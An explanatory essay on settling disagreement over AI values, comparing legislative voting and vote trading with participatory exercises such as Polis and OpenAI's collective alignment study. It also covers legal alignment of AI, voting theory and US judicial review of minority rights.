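# Legislative bargaining and bridging-based consensus as ways to settle disagreement over AI values

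## Two ways to turn disagreement into rules for AI

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the goals and values people intend for them. The technical part of this work is finding training methods that make a model follow a given set of rules reliably. The other part is deciding what the rules should be, and people disagree about that. Some users want a chatbot to give its opinion on abortion when asked, while others think a program that talks with millions of people should stay out of politics. A company that offers one model to all of them needs either a single set of rules or a principled way to vary the rules between users and countries.

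The big developers write down the rules for their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution and says in the announcement *Claude's new constitution* that its content directly shapes how Claude behaves. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec and describes it in *Our approach to the Model Spec* as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Both are AI constitutions, meaning written sets of principles that a developer uses to train a model's behaviour.

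Nobody can prove which principles are correct, so proof can't settle what goes into the document. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, observe that reasonable people disagree about which considerations bear on a decision and how much each one matters, and that it is uncertain whether such questions have a single right answer. This leaves what they call a justificatory gap. A developer that can't show its rules are correct has to defend them some other way, and the democratic proposal is to defend them politically, on the grounds that the people who live under the rules had a say in them.

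Some people also defend voting as a way of finding the truth. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 1,001 voters judge independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If each voter's chance is 45%, however, the majority is almost always wrong. Steingrüber and Baum add that real voters seldom judge independently, and that the theorem assumes a correct answer exists, which is in doubt here. The case for voting therefore depends mostly on the political defence, and on the procedure that gives people their say.

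### How a bill becomes a rule

Suppose a legislature wants a rule on whether chatbots may try to change their users' political views. A member writes a bill, usually with professional drafters and often with help from interested groups. The bill has to define political persuasion, name who must comply and set a penalty.

A committee then takes evidence from companies, civil liberties groups and officials. It can rewrite clauses or block the bill by never taking it up. If the bill survives, the full chamber considers amendments. One member wants an exemption for chatbots run by political parties, and another wants the ban to apply only in the month before an election. Members who dislike the bill may still vote for it in return for such a change or for support on an unrelated bill. The chamber then votes, usually by simple majority. In a two-chamber system the other house must pass the same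 text, and in many countries a president must sign it.

Finally, someone affected by the statute goes to court, and a judge has to decide whether "persuasion" covers a case the drafters never imagined. In countries with constitutional review, the judge can also strike the statute down for violating a protected right, and a ban on political speech by chatbots would be an obvious candidate. The final text may be nobody's first choice, but it still applies to the losing side, who can continue to campaign for repeal.

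### How an exercise becomes a rule

In a participatory exercise, members of the public submit, rate or discuss statements about how an AI system should behave. The organisers recruit participants, often a sample that resembles the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's. Software then scores the statements. Polis, the best-known program, sorts people who vote alike into opinion groups and favours statements that every group tends to accept. The organisers choose a minimum score, merge duplicates and reword the remaining statements as principles.

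The next step is to train the model, usually with constitutional AI, which *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes in two stages. The model first learns from responses it has revised using excerpts of the constitution. It then goes through reinforcement learning, with feedback from the constitution instead of human ratings.

On political persuasion, one participant might submit "The AI should never try to change how someone votes" and another "The AI should argue for a side if the user asks." Each could win support from only one group. A third statement, "The AI should explain the best case for each side", might win support from both and be adopted. It would not settle whether the AI may argue for one side on request, which was the point in dispute.

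Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind in 2023 with about 1,000 Americans. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a variant in which people judged examples of behaviour instead of voting on principles. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an automated system each proposed changes to the spec based on these disagreements, and the proposals went to internal review.

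Some of the 80% agreement may come from the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences and not from the text of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model read the Spec. The company also did not ask participants afterward whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant.

### Training AI on the law

Legislatures and courts have already settled many disagreements, so a developer could train its model to follow existing law instead of running a new process to settle them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this idea, called legal alignment, and describes three uses for law. The content of law can provide rules for a model to follow, methods of legal interpretation can help it apply vague instructions, and legal structures, such as an agent's duty of loyalty to a client, can serve as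 templates for the relationship between a model and its user.

The use of legal content bears most directly on disagreement over values. A legally aligned model would not make fraudulent claims in an advertisement or infringe copyright when building a website, even if the relevant law did not cover AI systems. Someone would still have to choose which country's law applies, which areas of law count and how to interpret them. Legal alignment differs from regulation, which places duties on the companies that build and use AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter, related approach that focuses on high-stakes settings such as government, where AI agents should refuse illegal orders from the people they serve.

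The main argument for this approach is that democratic law is more legitimate than any company document, because elected people made it in public and courts had to give reasons for applying it. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, adds that law is workable, since courts must eventually decide cases that ethicists can debate forever, and that a model can learn it from a huge stock of statutes and judgments. He cites as evidence that lawyers largely agree on what is legal that appeal courts uphold over 90% of US district court decisions. This figure overstates the agreement, because appeal courts defer to trial judges on many points.

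John Nay, whom Boeglin quotes, made an earlier and bolder version of the argument in a 2023 article. He argued that democracy already has a widely accepted method for eliciting people's values, combining them legitimately and keeping the result up to date. On this view, law is the best available record of public values. Legislators can lose their seats if they misjudge voters, whereas pollsters face no such penalty.

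The argument relies on an ideal form of democratic law, but developers can only train on existing law, which differs from country to country and reflects lobbying and old prejudice. Boeglin concedes that Congress is gerrymandered, that some presidents lost the national vote and that the Supreme Court is unelected, but answers that flaws in the law are a reason to reform it for everyone, and that any rival moral theory has a far weaker claim to legitimacy. This is a good argument against a company training its model on utilitarianism. It is much weaker against a participatory exercise, which is also a public procedure and whose organizers can also claim that people had a say.

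Obedience by machines would also have different effects from obedience by people. Kolt and colleagues point out that lawmakers write most laws expecting only partial enforcement. A self-driving car that never broke the speed limit would obey it even while carrying a dying passenger. The *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records that participants discussed "perfect enforcement" as a risk in its own right. Some laws are also plainly evil. Kolt and colleagues hold that a well-aligned system would refuse to carry out laws that support genocide or slavery, but they find no clean answer for, say, a tax law that harms a minority too weak to change it. Letting the model choose which laws to obey would again leave the decision to its developer's judgement.

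A different objection appears in the discussion of O'Keefe's 2022 post *Law-Following AI 1* on the forum LessWrong. If a law is obviously good, an AI that follows human preferences will already do what the law requires, so the law adds nothing. O'Keefe replies that the proposal covers a defined set of rules, not every law. A stronger reply is that human preferences give clear guidance only when people agree. When they disagree, the AI needs a way to rank their claims, and a legal system supplies one.

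### Why ask the public directly

Law gives little guidance on most of what a chatbot does. No statute settles how bluntly it should criticise a bad poem or whether it should volunteer a view on abortion. Kolt and colleagues accept that law encodes only a small part of a community's values, so they call legal alignment a lower bound. Some of the gaps are deliberate, because free-speech protections keep legislatures from regulating much political and offensive expression. Those are among the areas where OpenAI's participants departed from the Model Spec.

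Boeglin considers several ways to fill the gaps. A model could look for the moral purpose behind existing laws, fall back on an ethical theory, or defer to the views of the person or company it works for. People disagree about the first two as much as they did at the start. Deferring to the user works for the poem but works badly when the request would harm someone else, as when a user wants help flooding a forum with political messages.

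Legislatures are also slow. Kolt and colleagues cite the "pacing problem", law's tendency to react after a technology has changed, and note that the United States had passed no federal statute comparable to the European Union's AI Act. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) argue for democratic processes inside companies partly because companies are closer to the technical facts and can act sooner than a regulator. They add that AI crosses national borders, which limit a parliament's authority.

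Both routes allow rules to vary. Under legal alignment they vary by territory, with one set of rules in France and another in Japan. Beltoft and colleagues tie the variation more closely to the disagreement itself, proposing an AI constitution that would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision keeps the minority's wording beside the main one, with equal standing, if the dispute persists after informed discussion, involves an identifiable constituency and concerns values rather than facts. A model might then present the range of views, use the main wording by default and the minority's in some settings, or hand the decision to a person. An underdetermined provision leaves the matter open until the model is in use, for example where two countries' laws conflict.

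### Who has to obey the result

A statute binds the people and companies it covers, and a court can enforce it, whereas a participatory exercise normally advises its sponsor. OpenAI, for example, adopted some of the changes proposed from its exercise, deferred others and set some aside.

Ovadya and colleagues rank arrangements by how much power the sponsor gives up. At the lowest level, the company alone writes its rules on AI persuasion. At the second, a public process advises the company, which can use or ignore the advice. At the third, the process specifies rules that take effect unless the company uses a veto procedure it fixed in advance. At the fourth level the rules are binding, and at the top the public process also controls when and how it runs. They place Anthropic's 2023 exercise at the second level, and report that one of the public's clauses was used to train a deployed model.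 Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, complains that Anthropic's 2026 constitution neither mentions the exercise nor uses its lessons. The two accounts are compatible, and in both the company decided whether to use the public's input.

A company's own constitution is no more binding. Abiri recounts how Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The constitution did not cover military models, so the limits rested on a contract.

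Whether developers must train a model on a set of rules need not depend on how the rules were made, though. A parliament could oblige developers to adopt whatever an exercise produced. A company can also choose to train its model on statutes, and legal alignment as Kolt and colleagues describe it requires no regulation. The law would still bind the company, but the model would follow it only as far as the company had trained it to. So when a legislature outperforms an exercise, the reason may be its enforcement powers rather than its way of handling disagreement.

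### Four tests

The first test is how well minorities are protected, meaning what a small group can secure or block when everyone else opposes it. Representation isn't enough if the group loses every vote.

Moral conflict is harder to settle because some disputes have no wording that both sides can accept. A procedure must then pick a winner, strike a compromise that each side thinks is worse than its own position, or leave the question out. We can judge a procedure by which of these it does and whether the losing side has reason to accept the result.

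The resulting text should also be substantive enough to change what a model does in a case where people disagree. Boeglin considers the qualities in the popular formula "helpful, honest, and harmless" good but hardly a comprehensive guide. A principle that 95% of people accept may be popular because it resolves few disagreements.

The last test is resistance to organised pressure, meaning how far a small group with money or coordination can move the outcome. US agencies invite public comments before they issue detailed rules under a statute, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes this process as "dominated by repeat players" who can afford the technical work. An exercise that recruits its own sample is harder for organised groups to flood, but the few people who choose the prompts and set the cut-off are much easier to pressure than a thousand participants.

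## Majority voting and vote trading in legislatures

Under simple majority rule, a proposal passes when more people vote for it than against it. The best-known argument for the rule is a theorem from *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952). The theorem shows that, for choices between two options, simple majority is the only voting rule that meets four conditions, all of which sound like ordinary fairness.

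Hansen's *Kenneth O. May* (2009), a set of lecture slides, gives the set-up. Each voter counts as 1 if they prefer option x, −1 if they prefer option y and 0 if they don't care. A voting rule takes everyone's numbers and returns 1, −1 or 0 for the group, where 0 is a tie. The conditions are:

- Decisiveness: every possible set of votes gives exactly one result, which may be a tie.
- Anonymity: if two people swap votes, the result stays the same.
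- Neutrality: if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too, so the rule can't favour either option.
- Positive responsiveness: if x is tied or winning and one voter moves towards x, then x wins.

Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose 50 people vote for x and 50 for y. If everyone reverses their vote, the count is still 50 to 50, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse as well, and only a tie can do both. If one of y's supporters then switches to x, positive responsiveness means that x wins 51 to 49 and keeps winning as more people switch. The side with more votes therefore always wins.

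With three or more options, majority preferences can form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Even then, Dasgupta and Maskin show in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* that majority rule satisfies five similar conditions over a wider range of possible preferences than essentially any other rule.

### How strongly people care

May's model records each voter only as 1, −1 or 0, so someone whom a law would ruin has the same weight as someone who mildly likes it. Suppose a bill lets companies offer chatbots in the national language only. Ninety people each gain 1 unit of benefit from slightly cheaper service, and ten speakers of a minority language each lose 20. The bill passes 90 to 10, although the losses total 200 and the gains total 90.

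This sum assumes that we can compare one person's loss with another's, which nobody knows how to do precisely. In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez accept that the problem has no fully satisfactory answer and agree with the political scientist Robert Dahl that we "must guess intelligently about such things". That seems right, because refusing to guess amounts to treating all stakes as equal, which is often a bad guess.

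Majority rule gives the highest expected total benefit of any voting threshold if supporters and opponents feel about equally strongly on average and everyone votes for what they really want. *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules* (Charroin and Vanberg, 2024) derives this result for committees of any size. The result may not hold when a minority cares much more than the majority does.

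### Requiring more than a bare majority

Few legislatures run on bare majorities alone, because bills also have to get past committees, second chambers and presidents. Eight hostile members of a fifteen-member committee can block a bill that most of a 400-seat chamber would pass, and voters usually elect a second chamber from different districts or on a different schedule. In the United States, most bills also need the votes of 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and overriding a president's veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

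These hurdles make it more likely that a bill that passes has broad support, and they give an intense minority several chances to stop it. They also violate May's neutrality condition because they favour the default outcome, usually existing law, so they help a minority that wants the state to leave it alone. The minority-language speakers could use them to block the bill above. But if companies were already dropping the language and its speakers needed a new law to stop this, the same hurdles would make that law harder to pass.

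### How a vote trade works

Legislators who care about different issues can also trade votes across them, which is called logrolling. Each side gives way on issues it cares less about in return for winning on those it cares more about.

Suppose a legislature has three members, A, B and C. Bill 1 requires chatbots to work in a language that A's voters speak. It is worth +5 to A and −1 to each of B and C. Bill 2 requires chatbots to work well for blind users, many of whom live in B's district. It is worth +5 to B and −1 to each of A and C. If everyone votes sincerely, each bill loses 2 to 1. But if A and B agree to support each other's bills, both pass.

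| Outcome | A | B | C | Total | Total if C loses 6 per bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bill passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bill 1 only | +5 | −1 | −1 | +3 | −2 |
| Bill 2 only | −1 | +5 | −1 | +3 | −2 |
| Both pass | +4 | +4 | −2 | +6 | −4 |

The trade raises the total from 0 to +6. Suppose instead that C's voters work for small software firms that would have to pay for all this, and C loses 6 per bill. A and B still gain 4 each, but C loses 12, so the total is −4. In general, if C loses c on each bill, the total is 8 − 2c. The trade does good overall only when c is below 4, but A and B have the same reason to make it whatever c is.

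The deal is also fragile. A and B prefer passing both bills to passing neither. A and C prefer passing Bill 1 alone to passing both. B and C prefer passing neither to passing Bill 1 alone. Whatever the chamber does, two of its three members would prefer something else, which theorists call a majority cycle. If the vote on Bill 1 comes first, A can take B's vote and then oppose Bill 2, ending up with 5 instead of 4.

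Gordon Tullock, one of the economists who made the modern case for logrolling, claimed that it would make such cycles vanish. Miller reports in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* that about half a dozen scholars in the 1970s independently concluded nearly the opposite, that cycles are almost universal where majorities can gain by logrolling. In practice, deals hold because legislators meet again, and a member who breaks one will struggle to find a partner for the next.

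### The case for trading

Political scientists long condemned vote trading, or logrolling, as a devious way to frustrate the majority. In *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) argued that it repairs the main defect of majority rule, which is that it ignores how strongly voters feel. If one voter strongly opposes a measure and another weakly supports it, both can benefit when the first offers the second something in exchange for a vote against it. They claimed that trading changes a result only when the minority feels more strongly than the majority, because otherwise the minority won't concede enough on other measures to win the votes it needs.

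Their main example is a township of 100 farmers. Four or five farmers depend on each local road, and everyone shares the cost of repairs through a property tax. If the township votes on each road separately, no road gets repaired, because about 95 farmers would be paying for a road they don't use. If farmers trade votes, the roads get repaired.

Buchanan and Tullock point out that the roads get fixed too well. A farmer needs a bargain that covers only 51 of the 100 voters, and the other 49 pay their share regardless. Suppose a repair costs $1,000, or $10 per farmer. The 51 farmers in the bargain pay $510 between them, so they gain if the repair is worth more than $510 to them, even if it is worth nothing to anyone else. Every farmer belongs to some bargains and pays for repairs agreed in others, so the township may end up spending more than its members want.

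Buchanan and Tullock also describe implicit logrolling, in which a party bundles many policies into one programme and wins voters who each care about a different item. Explicit trading needs a small group that votes openly on a series of issues. It fails in a referendum, where the electorate is too large to bargain with and the secret ballot hides whether people keep their promises. Most participatory exercises resemble a referendum, because someone who rates statements about AI alongside a thousand strangers can't trade support on one statement for support on another.

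### When everyone trades and everyone loses

Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed that a series of trades, each good for both traders, can leave every member of a legislature worse off. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, set out their example, which has three voters and six bills:

| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | All six pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
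| Voter 1 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +2 |
| Voter 2 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | +2 |

Without trading, every bill passes 2 to 1 and each voter ends with a total of +2. But voter 2 hates Y and mildly likes X, while voter 3 hates X and mildly likes Y, so they agree to vote down both bills. Each gives up a gain of 2 but avoids a loss of 4, which raises their totals from 2 to 4. Voter 1 liked both X and Y, and falls from 2 to −4.

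Voter 1 then makes the same kind of deal with voter 2 to defeat W and Z. Voter 1 rises to −2, voter 2 rises to 6, and voter 3 falls to −2. Finally, voters 1 and 3 defeat T and V. Each of them gains 2, and voter 2 loses 6. All six bills have failed, and each voter ends with 0 instead of the 2 they would have had if nobody had traded.

In all of these trades, each trader gains 2 and the third voter loses 6. The example also shows a gap in Buchanan and Tullock's argument. On bill X, the opponent cares more (4) than either supporter (3 and 2), but less than the two supporters together (5). To win, the opponent only has to win over the supporter who cares least. So a minority can win by trading when its members care more than the members of the majority who care least, even if the majority has more at stake in total.

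In principle, all three voters could escape this outcome by agreeing to cancel their trades and go back to 2 each. Casella and Macé report a proof that, if groups of any size can trade, some sequence of trades always ends at a stable point where nobody can gain without someone else losing. However, legislators may not find that sequence, and the stable point may not have a high total or match what majorities want. Riker and Brams thought that occasional trades were probably good for society but that systematic trading was dangerous.

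Whoever writes the bills can do similar damage without any trading. Casella and Macé describe a result by the economists Câmara and Eguia, in which three voters each have a pet project worth +3 to them and −2 to each of the others. Voted on separately, each project fails 2 to 1. A single bill containing all three would also fail, because everyone would lose 1. But a drafter can split each project in half and write three bills, each combining halves of two different projects. Each bill gives +0.5 to two voters and −2 to the third, so each passes 2 to 1. All three projects then go through, and every voter ends up with −1.

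### Buying votes, with and without party leaders

Researchers can rarely observe logrolling directly, because they don't know what legislators really wanted or promised each other. Much of the evidence therefore comes from laboratory experiments. Casella, Palfrey and Turban (2012), in *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders*, studied a simpler kind of trade, in which people buy and sell votes for money on a single decision. They ran 16 sessions with 197 students at New York University and Caltech. In each of 25 rounds, a computer gave each participant a random value between 1 and 100 for getting their way, and participants could trade votes before the decision.

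In ten of the sessions, a side with three votes faced a side with two. In four of these, each side had one leader who controlled all its votes. The other six had five separate voters in an open market.

With leaders, theory predicts too few minority victories. Suppose each leader's value for winning is between 0 and 1, and the minority leader's is v. The majority leader accepts any bid above his own value, which is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, so a bid of b succeeds with probability b. The minority leader's average profit is then (v − b) × b, which is highest at b = v/2. That bid succeeds only if the minority leader's value is more than twice the majority leader's. The minority would therefore win 25% of the time, although it has the higher value 50% of the time.

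In the open market for votes, theory predicts that the minority will win too often. The voter who cares most on each side tries to buy enough votes to control the result, and most of the others sell. The outcome therefore depends on these two voters and very little on how many others agree with them. The minority is predicted to win 52.5% of the time, even though its members have the larger combined stake only 22.5% of the time.

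The students behaved much as predicted. The minority won less often than it should have in every session with leaders, and more often than it should have in every market session. Compared with no trading, participants earned more in every session with leaders and less in every market session.

The benefit of having leaders is probably smaller than it looks. The experimenters gave each leader one random value, so the side with two votes had as much at stake on average as the side with three. On that assumption, theory predicts that trading raises total benefit from 75% of the maximum to 94%. When each leader's value is instead the sum of the members' values, the experimenters calculated 95% without trading and 96.5% with it. The predicted harm from the open market is larger, a fall from 95% to 84%.

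### Trading when everyone must agree

The deal between A and B left C worse off, and C had no say in it. A rule requiring unanimous consent would have prevented this, but it would also have made every bill harder to pass. Charroin and Vanberg tested the idea by simulating committees that vote on up to 18 bills, with 10,000 random sets of preferences for each set-up. The simulated members traded whenever they gained from it, regardless of the effect on others. The table gives average benefits, where 1 is the benefit under unanimity without trading.

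| Committee | Majority, no trading | Majority, trading | Unanimity, trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members, 3 bills | 2 | 1.84 | 1.24 |
| 3 members, 18 bills | 2 | 1.52 | 1.87 |
| 5 members, 18 bills | 6 | 2.98 | 4.84 |

Trading makes majority rule worse and unanimity better, and the effect grows with the number of bills. With trading, unanimity overtakes majority rule at about nine bills for three members and twelve for five. Still, majority rule without trading does best throughout. This is partly because the simulated preferences were random, so nobody was in a permanent minority and supporters and opponents cared about equally strongly on average, which are the conditions that most favor majority rule.

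In Heidelberg, Charroin and Vanberg put 144 people into groups of three to vote on three projects with money at stake. The groups changed every round for 18 rounds. Members could chat and see each other's provisional votes, but their promises weren't binding.

Of the deals the model predicted under majority rule, people made about 45% of those that would raise the group's total, but only 22% of those that would lower it. The model also predicted that 67% of the projects with a negative total would pass, but only 36% did. Under unanimity, groups more often found outcomes that were good for everyone, but they took longer and passed nothing in 24% of cases.

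Some participants also cheated by promising a vote and switching at the last second. One participant complained in the chat of being "heavily traumatized". Legislators have more reason to keep their word because they have to work together for years. They may also have less reason to go easy on outsiders, since they bargain for their voters rather than themselves.

### Trading with yourself

After reviewing this literature, Casella and Macé conclude that neither logrolling nor buying votes reliably beats plain majority voting. They are more hopeful about systems in which voters move their own votes between issues without making deals. There are two main versions.

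With storable votes, each person gets a fixed number of votes to spread over several decisions. In the A, B and C example, everyone would get two votes. A puts both on Bill 1, B puts both on Bill 2, and C puts one against each. Both bills pass 2 to 1, as they did with logrolling, but without anyone having to find or trust a trading partner.

In quadratic voting, the cost of votes on an issue is the square of their number, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. People pay with money in the original version, which gives the rich more influence, but a later version gives everyone the same number of credits. People who believe that each extra vote is equally likely to change the outcome do best by casting votes in proportion to how much they care about each issue.

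When members have equal budgets, their votes show which issues each member cares about most, but not whether one member cares more than another. In the same example, each member now gets one credit, which they can divide as finely as they like. A, who cares five times as much about Bill 1 as about Bill 2, casts about 0.98 votes for Bill 1 and 0.20 against Bill 2, and B does the reverse. C cares equally about both bills and casts 0.71 votes against each. Each bill passes by 0.98 to 0.91, whether C loses 1 per bill or 6, because C has the same budget in both cases.

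In 2016, Casella and Sanchez tried both systems with 647 Californians recruited online, using four proposed state ballot measures. The measures concerned bilingual teaching, reporting immigrants to federal authorities, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the measures to show how much each mattered to them. About half then got one bonus vote to use on any measure. The others used a simplified quadratic system and could cast four ordinary votes or fewer, heavier ones.

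Neither system changed the result on any of the four measures. To see what might happen with other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random samples from each group of participants. On average, a minority won at least one measure in 35% of the samples with storable votes and 30% with quadratic votes. Both systems raised the average benefit. On a scale where 0% is deciding by coin toss and 100% is the best possible result, storable votes scored 85%, compared with 71% for majority voting, and quadratic votes scored 98%, compared with 94% for majority voting.

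These gains are modest, and some minority victories produced worse results than majority voting. When the simulations used people's actual votes, this happened in 28% of the storable-vote samples with a minority victory and 36% of the quadratic ones. Many participants also misused the quadratic system. About 40% put everything into a single heavy vote, though only 24% should have, given their stated priorities.

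People can also trade votes under quadratic voting. Casella and Macé point out that if two people agree on two issues but have different priorities, both can spend 1 credit on each issue instead of 4 on their favourite. Together they still cast two votes on each issue, and each person saves 2 credits.

### Who has something to trade

A small group benefits from logrolling if its votes can change the result and it has partners with different priorities. In a 100-seat chamber where two large parties hold 49 and 48 seats and a party for speakers of a minority language holds 3, those three votes decide the result whenever the large parties disagree. The small party can offer its votes in return for a rule on chatbot languages. If one large party held 60 seats instead, the three votes would be worth very little.

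If 60 members of a legislature oppose the other 40 on every issue, the 40 have no decisive votes to trade, despite their many seats. Casella and Macé note that logrolling doesn't help people who always lose. Storable votes can help them, because members can shift their own votes between issues without a trading partner. Suppose each member has three votes to use across three issues. If the majority spreads its votes evenly, it casts 60 on each issue, and the minority can win the one it cares about most by casting all 120 of its votes there. The majority can respond by concentrating its own votes, but it would have to guess which issue the minority will choose.

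To benefit from vote trading, a group also needs a legislator who cares enough about its interests to use a vote on its behalf. Children and foreign residents usually can't vote, and most people affected by an American chatbot live outside the United States and have no say in Congress. A group with no votes, or with votes that nobody needs, has to rely on legal rights that don't depend on its bargaining power.

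## Rights that a majority cannot vote away

An entrenched right is a legal protection that a court can enforce and an ordinary majority cannot repeal. A group with such a right can win in court even if nobody needs its votes. Most entrenched rights are in constitutions, which usually take a large majority to amend.

Suppose a legislature bans public offices from running chatbots in a minority language. A woman who relied on the benefits office's chatbot argues in court that the ban violates her right to equal treatment. She has to show that the law harms her and that the right covers her case. The state has to give its reasons for the ban, for example that translation is expensive. If the judges find those reasons too weak, they refuse to apply the law. Later courts follow the ruling, so the law has no effect even if nobody repeals it, and some European courts can remove it from the statute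 book. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, calls this power strong judicial review. The majority can respond by amending the constitution or by writing a new law that it can justify better.

How good the state's reasons must be depends on how the law sorts people. Justice Amy Coney Barrett sets out the American tests in her concurring opinion in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025):

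| The law sorts people by | The state must show that the law |
|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Sex | is substantially related to an important objective |
| Most other things, such as age or income | has some rational link to a legitimate aim |

States usually lose under the race test and win under the "rational link" test, so much of the argument in these cases is about which test applies.

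### Blocking a rule and getting one

The woman in the example could use her right to stop a ban on minority-language chatbots. If the benefits office had never offered such a chatbot, there would be no law for a court to strike down, and she would need an entitlement, a right to something the majority would otherwise refuse. Courts are better at blocking laws than at enforcing entitlements, because they can cancel a law on their own but need officials and money to set up a service.

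Equality rights can sometimes serve both purposes. In 2003 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that limiting marriage to a man and a woman violated the state constitution. Same-sex couples gained the right to marry because the state already offered marriage to everyone else. Equality rights are less useful to a group that needs something different from what others get. The benefits office could reply that it treats everyone equally because it gives everyone the same chatbot.

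American voting law used to entitle some racial minorities to a district in which they made up most of the voters. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act bans voting practices that give racial minorities less opportunity to elect the candidates they want, and in 1986 the Supreme Court read it to mean that states must sometimes draw such districts. Challengers had to show that the minority was large and compact enough to form a majority in a district, that its members voted alike, and that white voters usually voted as a bloc to defeat its candidates.

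The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) describes how the Court narrowed this rule. Louisiana drew one majority-Black district out of six, and added a second after voters and civil rights groups sued. Self-described "non-Black voters" then sued over the new map, and the Court ruled for them six to three in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). Challengers now need evidence that strongly suggests a state deliberately gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. They must also rule out that the state was only seeking a partisan advantage, which federal law allows.

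Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court should never have given racial groups "an entitlement to roughly proportional representation" (Bomboy, 2026, *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering*). In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan said the new standard of proof was nearly impossible to meet. Louisiana's governor quickly suspended the state's House primaries so that legislators could draw another map (CBS News, *Supreme Court weakens Voting Rights Act in major redistricting case*).

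Section 2 is an ordinary statute that Congress could repeal, not an entrenched right. The entrenched right in the case was the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and the people who invoked it wanted to remove a majority-Black district. When everyone holds a right, members of the majority can use it too.

### Which groups courts should protect

The standard American theory of when courts should review laws more strictly began in a footnote to *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938). Courts normally presume that laws are valid, because voters can get bad ones repealed. Justice Harlan Stone suggested that this presumption might not hold where "prejudice against discrete and insular minorities" stops ordinary politics from protecting them. He also raised the possibility of stricter review for laws that restrict the political process. He left both questions open because the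 case did not depend on them (InfoUSA, *Harlan Fiske Stone*).

The legal scholar John Hart Ely built a theory on this footnote in his 1980 book *Democracy and Distrust*. He argued that legislatures should choose between competing values and that courts should keep that process fair. Losing a vote doesn't justify a court's intervention, because the losers can bargain and win next time. A court should intervene when those in power shut their opponents out, or when prejudice keeps a minority out of the bargaining. If 60 members of a legislature always outvote the other 40, the 40 have a claim under Ely's theory if the 60 refuse to deal with them because of who they are, but not if the two sides simply disagree.

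Judges have to decide which groups qualify, and American judges have been strict. *Skrmetti* concerned a 2023 Tennessee law that bans puberty blockers and hormones for minors who want to live as a different gender, but allows the same drugs for conditions such as early puberty. Three transgender minors, their parents and a doctor argued that the law denied them equal protection. The Supreme Court upheld the law in June 2025. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that it sorts patients by age and diagnosis, so the state needed only a rational reason for it. He found that the legislature's findings about sterility and later regret met that standard.

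The claimants replied that only transgender people seek treatment for the banned diagnoses. Roberts relied on a 1974 case about a California insurance programme that covered many disabilities but excluded some that result from pregnancy. The Court had found no discrimination against women as a class because, although only women become pregnant, the programme also covered women. Similarly, transgender minors can still get the drugs for other conditions. This reasoning lets a legislature burden a small group heavily if the law names something that only the group's members need and challengers can't show that the wording is a pretext.

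The majority did not decide whether transgender people are a group that courts should specially protect. Barrett, joined by Thomas, argued that they are not. Under the Court's test, which grew out of the 1938 footnote, a group must have obvious or unchanging traits that distinguish it, a history of discrimination, and little political power. The Court has declined to give this special protection to people with mental disabilities, the elderly and the poor. As far as Barrett could tell, it has never accepted a new group under this test. American courts have therefore given minorities less protection than Ely's theory calls for.

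### Waldron's objection

Waldron argues that people disagree about rights as much as they disagree about anything else. A constitution may promise equal protection without saying whether this permits affirmative action. Someone has to decide, and judges do it by majority vote, as legislators do, so five justices outvote four however good the dissenters' arguments are.

Jeremy Waldron imagines a citizen on the losing side of a decision who asks why these people got to make it, and why they didn't give more weight to those among them who agree with her. Legislators can reply that she had an equal vote in choosing them, and that majority rule treats every vote equally, a property that May's theorem makes precise. Supreme Court justices can say only that elected politicians appointed them. They also vote by majority, but the usual defence of majority rule is that it is fair among people who each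 have a right to an equal say, and justices have no such right because they don't represent anybody.

Waldron also thinks that people use the phrase "tyranny of the majority" too freely. Someone who loses a vote about rights is a victim only if the decision is wrong and damages that person's own rights. The worry arises when the people outvoted are the ones whose rights are at stake, as when white legislators outvoted Black legislators on racial equality. Abortion doesn't divide people this way, since many men support abortion rights and many women oppose them.

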